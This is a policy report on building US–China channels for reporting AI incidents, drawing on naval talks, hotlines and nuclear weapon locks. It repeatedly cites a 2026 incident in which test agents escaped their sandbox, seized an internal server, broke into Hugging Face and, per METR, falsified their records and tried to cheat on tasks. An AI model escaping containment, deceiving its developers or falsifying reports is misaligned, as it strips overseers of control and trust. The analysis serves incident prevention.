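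If everything had gone well, Washington could have warned Beijing on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. That would have been too late to protect the hospital's files, but the hospital could still have learned which credentials to replace, and the Chinese government could have learned that the intrusion came from a runaway test and that no American official had ordered it. Washington could not have promised that the danger was over. OpenAI finished shutting down its work with that family of research models by 23 July, but found one more copy running on 29 July. It had halted all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Beijing would have needed several more messages to follow these developments.

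### What American companies must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

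California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the threat is imminent, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). For an incident that OpenAI discovered on 20 July, the ordinary deadline would have been 4 August. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. These deadlines apply only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident.

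Californian officials decided that the July attack fell outside the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED attributed this partly to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read that exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. In July they doubted that anyone could prove deception, since it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's finding that agents falsified their records considerably strengthens the case for deception, but it was published 16 days after the hearing. The law also requires greater catastrophic risk, which is still hard to show for an attack that injured nobody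 and cost little.

Like the attack on Hugging Face, an intrusion in which a Chinese ministry lost files would not have met this definition. An intrusion at a Chinese hospital might have met it, under one of the categories based on harm, if it had disrupted treatment and injured a patient. But the developer might not learn of the injury unless the hospital or the Chinese government told it.

A report to California also doesn't automatically reach the officials who would talk to Beijing. California's law lets the state pass reports to the federal government, but the state must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A report that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's systems would raise all of these concerns. The law does exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which should make companies franker.

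The federal government moved closer to its own system that autumn. In September its framework for overseeing advanced models still had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. NIST and two federal security agencies published practices for incidents during training and testing. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. They also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such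 an incident.

The July break-in and the takeover of OpenAI's internal server that its staff found on 5 July both meet that definition. If the companies cooperate, a federal official should now hear of such an event sooner than anyone had to be told in July. But the published practices are voluntary, and Tam found in late November that bills in Congress to require incident reports had not become law. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and outside evaluators to report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI has asked California to toughen its AI law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

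### What Chinese companies must report

If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into an American hospital, the US government would depend on what the Chinese government knew. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to give users a way to report problems and to report "illegal content" to the government. Because the regulation deals with what an AI service shows to the public, a company could comply fully without ever reporting an agent that had entered a foreign network.

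China's cybersecurity rules are broader and set much shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's leading AI regulator, have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious network incident, and most other operators four hours. Whoever runs the damaged network must make the report. A Chinese hospital that American agents had attacked would therefore have to alert its government within hours, while OpenAI had up to 15 days to alert California and, in the officials' view, no duty to do so.

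A Chinese laboratory whose agent attacked an American hospital would be in a different position, because the damaged network would be abroad. The laboratory might still have to report harm to its own network. OpenAI's agents took over one of OpenAI's own servers before they reached Hugging Face, and a Chinese company in the same situation might have had to tell the authorities within four hours of noticing, if the damage was serious enough. The CAC might then receive a report of an ordinary security breach, with no sign that an AI agent had caused it or might go on to attack someone else. Beijing can also demand information from its companies without a published rule, but it would first have to know that something had happened.

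### Where to set the threshold

Triolo told VOA that domestic reporting duties would have to come first, though a government can also pass on what its companies volunteer, and American companies volunteered a good deal in 2026. A reporting duty would make the absence of warnings more informative. Beijing can take a month without warnings from Washington as a sign that American agents have probably stayed out of Chinese networks only if American companies have to report such intrusions and are able to detect them.

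Wei and Heim compare reporting systems by seven features: their purpose, who sends and receives the reports, the type of event, how far the danger has developed, whether the law requires reporting, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. They divide the danger's development into a hazard inside a system, a situation in which that hazard meets the outside world, a near miss and actual harm. A threshold sets how far a danger must develop before a company has to report it. In OpenAI's case, the shared server through which supposedly isolated agents could exchange messages was a hazard. The agents' takeover of the server was a near miss for everyone outside the company, and the break-in at Hugging Face was harm.

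Under a reporting threshold based on harm, like most of California's definition, officials would have heard nothing until at least 11 July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report the takeover it discovered on 5 July, six days before the attack. Questions from officials might then have delayed the tests that resumed on 7 July.

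But a low threshold could produce more reports than officials can handle. Arnold and Llerena recall that before the attack METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. OpenAI later searched millions of runs for similar conduct. If each attempt produced a report, an official would easily miss the one about a captured server. OpenAI's own staff made roughly this mistake on 27 June, when they correctly linked the suspicious traffic to agents using a message board but decided that the test could go on.

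One option is to set a low threshold for reports within each country and a higher one for warnings between governments. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can cover a wide range of events if the reports are brief, and should reserve narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. A company might then send its own government a short note about every escape from a sandbox, and the government would forward only those that concerned the other country. Specialists have also proposed graded tiers for such messages.

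The choice of the higher threshold still matters. Triolo's likely trigger, unauthorised access to a network in either country, would have covered a break-in at a Chinese ministry from the first day. Chan's suggested focus on serious physical or economic harm might have excluded it if the agents had only copied files. Officials would expect a foreign intelligence service to steal files quietly from a ministry, so such a theft is among the accidents they are most likely to misread. Triolo's trigger is therefore better for a channel meant to prevent misunderstanding.

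Near misses are harder to share with a rival. On 5 July Washington could have told Beijing only that agents had seized a server inside an American company. The message would have revealed a weakness at a leading laboratory, but it would have identified no Chinese victim and given Chinese officials little to do. The software flaw behind the takeover was more useful to share, because other users of the same product might have been exposed. OpenAI reported the flaw to the product's maker on 6 July, and a fix from the maker can protect Chinese users without any message between governments.

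Victims should report attacks as well as developers. In July the victim knew of the attack four days before the developer knew that its agents were responsible. Wei and Heim point to American aviation, where one central system receives most reports of wildlife collisions but at least ten others contribute, sometimes adding details about a collision already on file. An AI channel would work better if each government also collected reports from hospitals, ministries and companies that suspect an agent has attacked them, and could ask the other government whether any developer in its country recognised the traces.

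Companies will be less candid if their reports can be used against them. Wei and Heim note that few systems both help an industry learn from its accidents and punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine deters people from reporting. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the July attack, and Hoefer observes that a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. A company has a further reason to hold back if it expects its report to reach a foreign government. Where a full report would interfere with containing the incident, Arnold and Llerena would allow a bare notice first and the details later. On 20 July, such a notice could have named the network that the agents had entered, listed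 the stolen credentials and stated that OpenAI was shutting down the tests.

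## A standing incident dialogue modelled on military talks at sea

Even a simple notice needs someone in Washington to send it, someone in Beijing to read it, and an agreed routine for what they do next. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has proposed such a routine, modelled on talks that American and Chinese officers have held since 1998 about dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft.

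### The IAPS design

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, September 2026) recommended a standing dialogue with four functions. Officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consult after they occur. Each government would appoint a representative to lead its side of a coordinating group. Subgroups would cover both civilian and military matters and include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce the dialogue in phases. Existing defence channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone straying towards a foreign ship.

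In July, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* had provisionally recommended notification procedures for a bilateral channel, because the two countries lead in frontier AI and more members would bring more competing agendas. Taking part would be voluntary, and neither side would have to accept limits on its AI. Officials would share technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists. They would not use the channel to assign blame, trade intelligence, debate AI policy or discuss attacks that clearly came from the other government, which they would handle elsewhere. Civilian agencies would run the channel and exchange messages regularly, even when nothing had gone wrong.

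A three-tier framework would determine when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. Elmgren and Koh draw on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The Hugging Face attack shows why these need different procedures. In late June, the only useful thing Washington could have told Beijing was that models under test had begun to behave in a new way. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could have sent a brief notice of the intrusion on 20 July, and the two sides would have needed to ask and answer questions in the following days.

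Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The definition leaves out slow problems such as a gradual loss of performance. It might also leave out the quiet copying of files from a Chinese ministry. Paul Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorised access to a network, would cover that case.

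Definitions, one of the four functions, may be harder to agree on than they look, because the two sides can mean different things by the same words. Kimmel, drawing on his experience as an American diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Technical categories are less ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests three from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Officials could begin with misuse and malfunction, which already appear in Elmgren and Koh's definition.

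### The maritime talks since 1998

The American defence secretary, William Cohen, and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The text is short and is available in "The World and Japan" Database (1998), a Japanese collection of diplomatic documents. Delegations led by an admiral or general meet once a year for two or three days, and the countries take turns as host. Specialists study particular questions in working groups. If both sides agree, they can call a special meeting about a specific concern. They keep the details of their talks private and release only an agreed summary. Either side can leave on three months' notice.

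Three of Godek and Elmgren's functions have counterparts in this agreement. Officers discuss how to interpret the rules of navigation, exchange information at regular meetings, and can review an incident at a special one. The confidentiality rule would also fill a gap in the September texts on the AI channel. But the agreement has no procedure for notification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015) says it only arranged meetings "to talk about talking", with nothing on communication during a crisis. The maritime talks therefore offer no evidence on whether notification, the most urgent part of the AI design, would work.

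The agreement's early record was poor, although Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, judged in 2000 that it had succeeded in building confidence. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two militaries needed eight years of talks to arrange their first joint exercise under the agreement, a search-and-rescue drill in 2006. They held no meetings under it in 2007.

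*China, U.S. to Discuss Recent Naval Confrontations* (Minnick, 2009) reported that the two sides agreed to a special session in July 2009, after Chinese ships harassed American surveillance vessels that spring. The session is the nearest precedent for the review function, but it settled little. When the Americans raised several more unsafe manoeuvres in Honolulu in October 2010, the Chinese delegation denied that accidents were possible and blamed any danger on American operations near China, according to the Congressional Research Service.

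Beijing suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Officers met in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021 (The Washington Times, 2024). By then the Pentagon had counted more than 180 encounters it considered risky, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*.

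The talks have been steadier since 2024. That November, China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime meeting went ahead, as the Vietnamese website Nghiên cứu Biển Đông reported. The Chinese air force attended as well as the navy, according to the South China Morning Post. This mattered because China had mostly sent naval officers in earlier years, even though its fighters were also intercepting American planes. Further meetings followed in Shanghai in April 2025, covered in Marine Link's *US, Chinese Military Officials Discuss Safety* (2025), and in Hawaii that November, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted another in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026.

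It is hard to say how many collisions the talks prevented, if any. In 2014 the two countries adopted rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, but separate working groups negotiated those after a proposal from Xi. The Watch, a defence magazine, quotes Kurt Campbell, a former senior American diplomat, who wrote in 2025 that the Chinese side had resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road". That claim is too strong, given that China adopted the 2014 rules. The magazine's own complaint, that recent military talks had still not produced a reliable line of communication for a crisis, is better founded.

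The talks achieved little partly because American officers wanted encounters near China's coast to be safe, while Chinese officers wanted American patrols there to end. A procedure that makes the patrols safer also makes them easier to continue, so Beijing had some reason to leave the danger in place. Schriver later concluded that China was more interested in stopping the patrols than in the agreement it had signed. Campbell argued in 2014 that China also deters opponents by keeping them uncertain, and so gains less from familiarity between the two forces.

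An escaped AI agent is a better subject for cooperation than a military encounter at sea, because it serves neither government. That advantage would shrink if Beijing came to see American AI development itself as the provocation, and a warning channel as a way to make that development tolerable.

Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some value in it. The history of the maritime talks supports keeping the subject narrow. In 2008 the Chinese side wanted to discuss policy disputes at the maritime meetings, and the Americans resisted. By then the two governments had set up separate defence policy talks for such disputes. Kimmel would likewise leave export controls, the most contentious AI subject, to the economic channels that already discuss them.

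### The hotline record

The telephone lines between Washington and Beijing are a closer test of the notification function. Elmgren and Koh cite the lines' failures as a reason to build something new. They are right about the general pattern, but two of their details need correcting.

The presidents' hotline dates from May 1998. A year later, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the hotline also went unanswered after the 2001 collision. But Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, reports that nobody used the hotline then, and that Chinese officials ignored calls from American diplomats in Beijing for 24 hours. War on the Rocks reports that the foreign ministry took 12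 hours to answer the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Prueher, a retired admiral, had cultivated contacts in the Chinese military since the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996, when he had wished for a Chinese officer's telephone number.

The Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries followed in 2008. Elmgren and Koh object that a caller must give 48 hours' notice. That is the ordinary rule, but under a text on military crises reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, either side may request a call without notice during a crisis. The notice requirement is therefore less of an obstacle than they suggest, although the other side still has to take the call.

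Officers have used the defence telephone link mainly for routine business, beginning in May 2008 with American relief flights after the Sichuan earthquake. In some confrontations, the Americans may not have tried it. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, said he had not used it when Chinese vessels harassed the USNS Impeccable in March 2009. Pacific Forum found no sign that anyone used it when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016.

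Elmgren and Koh write that China left the link dormant during Pelosi's visit in 2022 and again in 2023, when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. Their evidence for 2022 is that China cancelled other military talks, which made the link useless in practice. They do not cite a refused call. The evidence for 2023 is stronger. Kimmel recounts that when Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, tried to reach his counterpart, the Chinese military did not connect the call. In Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry from spiralling into crisis*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China in President Biden's White House, says that a hotline has some value but that the real question is whether China would use it.

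### The US–Soviet risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a line between leaders. They set it up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. In 1987 they agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. The centres exchange written notifications, so leaders don't have to call each other to pass on a message. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber crises.

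Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI Risk Reduction Center similar to the American nuclear centre, which is directed by a State Department official with a senior military officer as deputy. At the AI centre, the deputy would come from CAISI.

Written notices suit AI incidents better than calls do. In 2001 Washington needed Beijing to return its crew, and could not arrange that with officials who wouldn't answer its calls. A Chinese hospital that read an American notice could replace its stolen passwords even if Beijing never acknowledged the notice. But silence would do more damage in a case like Hugging Face, where OpenAI and its victim had to compare records to trace the attack.

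The nuclear centres also had regular work, because arms-control agreements required the two sides to notify each other of events such as missile launches. An AI centre would start with nothing to send unless the governments agreed on routine subjects. Flaws in open-source software could be one. Kimmel asked specialists to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue, and those who had taken part in official US–China talks rated only two as more likely than not to make progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix such flaws. News of these flaws would be useful to both countries even when there was no incident, and would give the staff practice.

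Even a regular exchange can end abruptly. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. According to War on the Rocks, such a break still has some value, because a government that departs from an established practice gives others an early sign of trouble.

### Would the channel work in a crisis?

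Beijing has been slowest to answer when it thought the United States had wronged it, as in 1999 and 2001, or when it would have had to explain its own conduct, as with the balloon in 2023. AI incidents could produce either situation. An American AI agent inside a Chinese ministry's network would resemble the earlier cases, and a Chinese agent inside an American power company's network would resemble the balloon.

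To protect the dialogue from political disputes, Elmgren and Koh suggest civilian hosts and routine use. They reason that political shocks disrupt military contacts most easily. But Kimmel notes that China also suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, so a civilian host would give limited protection. The case for routine use is better, since the maritime talks continued during the 2024 dispute over arms sales. However, they stopped during the larger dispute in 2022, and the worst AI incidents might come during a dispute of that size.

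Chinese officials also have reason to ask whether Washington would keep taking part. The United States suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, and after the 2001 collision Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, allowed them only case by case. The AI dialogue that began in Geneva did not continue after the Biden administration.

A government might also send a false warning. It could present its own espionage as the work of a runaway agent, or raise an alarm to see how the other side defends itself. As a safeguard, Elmgren and Koh propose restricting messages to technical facts in a standard template. This helps where the recipient can check the facts for itself. Chinese investigators could test a stolen password or look for a server's address in their logs, but they could not verify that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Leaving blame out of the channel would avoid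 a quarrel that the two sides cannot settle. In 2015 they promised not to steal commercial secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies, and Kimmel observes that neither trusted the other to judge intent. But excluding blame would also leave a suspicious victim with nowhere to challenge the sender's story until the review afterwards, and the sender could still withhold its records then.

Partial warnings are more likely than outright lies. A company will want its name left out, and an intelligence agency may want to keep a software flaw secret for its own use. The recipient can still act on a partial warning if it includes what to look for in the recipient's own systems. The sender may leave out as much through ignorance as through secrecy. Elmgren and Koh concede that poor domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they would start on the channel anyway, because AI risks are growing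 quickly and a channel takes time to build. That is reasonable for a voluntary channel, provided each notice separates what officials have confirmed from what a company has told them.

Either side could still make its participation depend on other demands. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that China has sought concessions for joining earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, since neither would then gain by holding out. As evidence of concern on both sides, they point to American alarm over Anthropic's hacking model Mythos, Xi's warnings about loss of control, and China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

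The September agreement to establish a channel suggests they were right about the first step. The two governments' incentives may be less equal later. After the American break-ins of 2026, Washington would probably send more warnings than it received at first, and it could be the first to ask for something in return. Kimmel describes a less visible failure, in which neither government acts but both keep talking because they find it useful, perhaps to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

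### Who would run it

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from CAISI. The State Department already hosts the nuclear centre, and CAISI already works with the main American laboratories. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the CAC, the regulator that oversees security assessments of AI models, or the CAC might lead. The CAC is both a Communist Party body and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh would prefer it to take part as a state body.

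The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, doubts that agencies like these can do the job yet. Its *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which power lies with officials who lack the means to evaluate frontier models rather than with those who understand them. CAISI, for example, cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, although it was publishing on Chinese models again that summer. Other agencies also have expertise, notably the Department of Energy, which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024.

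China's foreign ministry has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI. The country also has no close equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes, only some of which test models. Cai Qi, a senior aide to Xi, sits on the party commission above the CAC, and the Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the top leadership quickly. That is a good argument for letting the CAC lead, or at least for letting its specialists read an American notice before diplomats decide what it means.

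The Asia Society accepts that mistrust remains fundamental but thinks bureaucratic weakness may be the more immediate obstacle. It goes too far in attributing the collapse of the Geneva talks mainly to the generalist diplomats and White House staff who ran them on both sides. Doshi, who led the negotiations that set up those talks, told Mint that the Americans had put technical experts in leading roles and that Beijing had not. Whichever account is right, Biden's national security adviser found the incoming Trump administration largely uninterested, and that alone could have ended the talks. Poor staffing better explains why the only meeting produced so little.

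The argument is stronger for the dialogue's first function. A presidential order of June 2026 directs American security agencies to use a classified test to define which models count as dangerous in cyber operations. Officials can hardly agree on a threshold with Beijing if they are not allowed to reveal their own.

Neither pair of agencies that Elmgren and Koh suggest has led the talks so far. Treasury Secretary Bessent has run the American side with a small staff, which the Asia Society warns will struggle to coordinate the other departments. In May, people close to Beijing told Mint that Liao Min, a vice finance minister, was involved in discussing the dialogue with Washington. So the officials who can arrange a summit agreement on AI are not the ones who would recognise a stolen credential. An under secretary at the Department of War is also designing the process for American companies'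 incident reports. If those reports go to the department, a civilian channel will depend on the military for its information.

A narrow channel still needs much less than the Asia Society wants for the dialogue as a whole. Its staff would need prompt reports, a technical expert on call and permission to send a message, but they would not have to decide when a company may release a model. On the American side, getting permission could take the longest if the State Department had to consult CAISI, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the White House about every notice. The agencies could agree in advance which facts an officer may send immediately, and consult only before disclosing the company's name or the flaw that the agent exploited.

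## Nuclear weapon locks: sharing a safety device with a rival

Sharing a safeguard in advance might prevent an accident, whereas a warning helps a rival deal with one that has already begun. The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States developed these locks around 1960 and later wanted the Soviet Union to have similar ones, but refused to share them with China and Pakistan.

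### How the locks work

The earliest versions were mechanical combination locks. Some blocked a circuit in the weapon, and others kept people away from the control panel. Sanger and Broad (2007), in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, describe the modern kind as a switch in the firing circuit. The user must enter a numeric code, which starts a timer for arming and detonation. Most switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong codes, and some then set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead.

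Installing the lock is the difficult part. A thief with time and tools could wire around a switch near the surface, so designers bury the lock deep inside the weapon. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a lock to taking out a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". An engineer can therefore explain the principle of the lock without revealing much about a warhead, but instructions for installing it would reveal a good deal.

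The United States first wanted the locks because of its allies. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy them for all nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, according to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Officials' fears included "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

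A lock cannot stop a president from ordering an attack by mistake, and it protects nobody if its owner bypasses it. American commanders resisted the locks at first because they feared they would malfunction in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that launch checklists included this combination until 1977. The Air Force replied that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, a government that gives a rival a lock cannot assume that the rival's officers will use it properly.

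### What Moscow received

Locks on American weapons could not stop a rogue Soviet officer from launching a missile that might land in the United States. Soviet leaders had their own reason to want control over their officers, and locks did not reduce the leaders' ability to order an attack. Neither government therefore lost much military advantage from sharing the idea.

The United States offered the lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, and the Soviets developed a similar system. Accounts differ on how much the United States shared. According to RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), it "shared technology" with its main rival. Officials told Sanger and Broad that it had shared ideas about such safeguards but no technologies. The officials' account is more precise and fits better with the Soviets having developed their own system. They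 probably received the principle and perhaps some advice, but no American hardware.

The two countries exchanged more detail after the Cold War, when US officials worried about the security of Russian weapons and facilities. Both governments declassified information about warheads so that they could share safety and security methods faster. By then they were no longer competing as they had in 1971, so this exchange is a weaker precedent for the United States and China today.

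Locks of this kind proved useful when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but could not operate the weapons, because Russia controlled the codes and command system they depended on. Soviet engineers might have built such locks without American advice, so the episode is better evidence that the locks are useful than that sharing them helped.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts cooperation on nuclear weapons. The United States found a way to help France, an ally, without handing over designs. From the early 1970s, French scientists described their approaches to warhead design, and American scientists told them whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance" or "20 questions". This method limits what the helper reveals, but the recipient must first describe its own work, and few governments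 would do that for a rival.

### Why China and Pakistan went without

In the early 1990s China asked for information to help it develop its own locks. The Clinton administration refused. Its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and show Chinese scientists how American systems worked. RAND adds that the two countries' specialists had worked together too little, although circumstances otherwise favoured sharing.

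American and Chinese weapons scientists did meet in that decade. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) describes nine trips to China by Danny Stillman, an American weapons scientist, between 1990 and 1999. With Chinese permission, he visited nearly all of the country's secret nuclear weapons facilities and talked at length with scientists and generals. The visits were only beginning when Beijing asked about the locks, so they do not refute RAND's explanation. Stillman was also an intelligence analyst, and he collected the names of more than 2,000 Chinese weapons scientists. Such contacts can give both governments new reasons for suspicion.

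Washington considered helping Pakistan at least twice. The first time was in 1998, after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, when the Clinton administration still hoped to make it give up its weapons. Washington considered it again after the attacks of September 2001, because American officials feared that the Taliban would seek Pakistani warheads once US forces entered Afghanistan. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to share the locks, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that this would break both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Some in the administration also feared that it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" with which Washington could disable their arsenal.

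The Bush administration instead spent almost $100 million over six years on training, fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. Pakistan was often unwilling to show how or where it used the equipment, since that might reveal where it kept its weapons. Governments are wary of arms-control inspections for the same reason. A former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". Pakistan's Foreign Office, in a statement carried by Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), called their account exaggerated. It described the cooperation as "rudimentary" training and ideas, with "red lines" that protected Pakistan's control procedures.

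Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the refusal made the world more dangerous. He wanted to give the locks to any country that acquired nuclear weapons, including China and Iran, because he thought preventing unauthorised use mattered most. In *No PALs For Paks*, the nuclear analyst Lewis (2007) recalled a friend's more cautious proposal from 1999 that Washington declassify basic information about the locks, so that Pakistan could build its own without having to trust an American component. Pakistan reportedly developed its own version eventually, and if so, the American refusal only delayed the safeguard.

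### Could a lock make an arsenal more dangerous?

According to RAND, American policymakers also worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons more ready for use if it had better control over them. Kerr and Nikitin (2007) told the US Congress in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* that Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads unassembled, with the nuclear core separate from the explosives and both separate from the missiles and aircraft. A rogue officer or a terrorist would have had to collect and assemble the parts. A government that trusted its locks might decide it no longer needed this precaution.

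Whether the danger rises or falls depends on how many more weapons the government keeps ready. Suppose a lock makes a ready weapon 80% less likely to be misused. If the government then keeps ten weapons ready where it used to keep one, the total risk doubles, because ten locked weapons are as dangerous as two unlocked ones. With fewer than five ready weapons, the country would still be safer than before. The lock would also help if Pakistan assembled its weapons during a crisis with India, which it might do with or without American help.

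American history offers some support for the worry. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the locks. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also removed a reason for keeping weapons at home and allowed the United States to spread them more widely in Europe.

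It is less clear how much this argument influenced the decision on Pakistan. Sanger and Broad's long account of the debates covers the legal obstacles, the fear of revealing American secrets and the suspected kill switch, but not readiness. The objection was also weak in the Soviet case, because Moscow already kept many missiles ready to fire.

RAND applies the argument to AI. If China's systems became more controllable, its government would be more likely to use them in the armed forces and other settings where a failure could be catastrophic. A slightly safer but still unreliable system might then start a crisis, when nobody would have risked using it without the improvement. Beijing could raise the same objection to anything that made American military AI more dependable.

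The effect of sharing a safeguard depends on what the recipient would do without it. A laboratory that already tests hacking agents will probably keep testing them, so a better way to confine them should reduce the danger. But if an army has held back a targeting system because it makes too many mistakes, a modest improvement could persuade commanders to use it.

### The value of earlier contact

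RAND also concludes that American and Chinese AI specialists should get to know each other before their governments need them to cooperate. It credits earlier contact between experts with helping the United States and the Soviet Union share the locks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also stresses ties between technical experts in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, his study of cooperation on nuclear safety.

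The comparison cannot establish how much the contact mattered. Pakistan faced a legal barrier that the Soviet Union did not, and China asked for help at a different time and from a different administration. Governments that want to cooperate are also more likely to let their scientists meet, so the meetings may be partly a result of goodwill. Still, early contact carries little risk if the specialists begin with subjects that reveal little, and RAND thinks meetings could be useful even if they only confirmed where the two sides already agreed.

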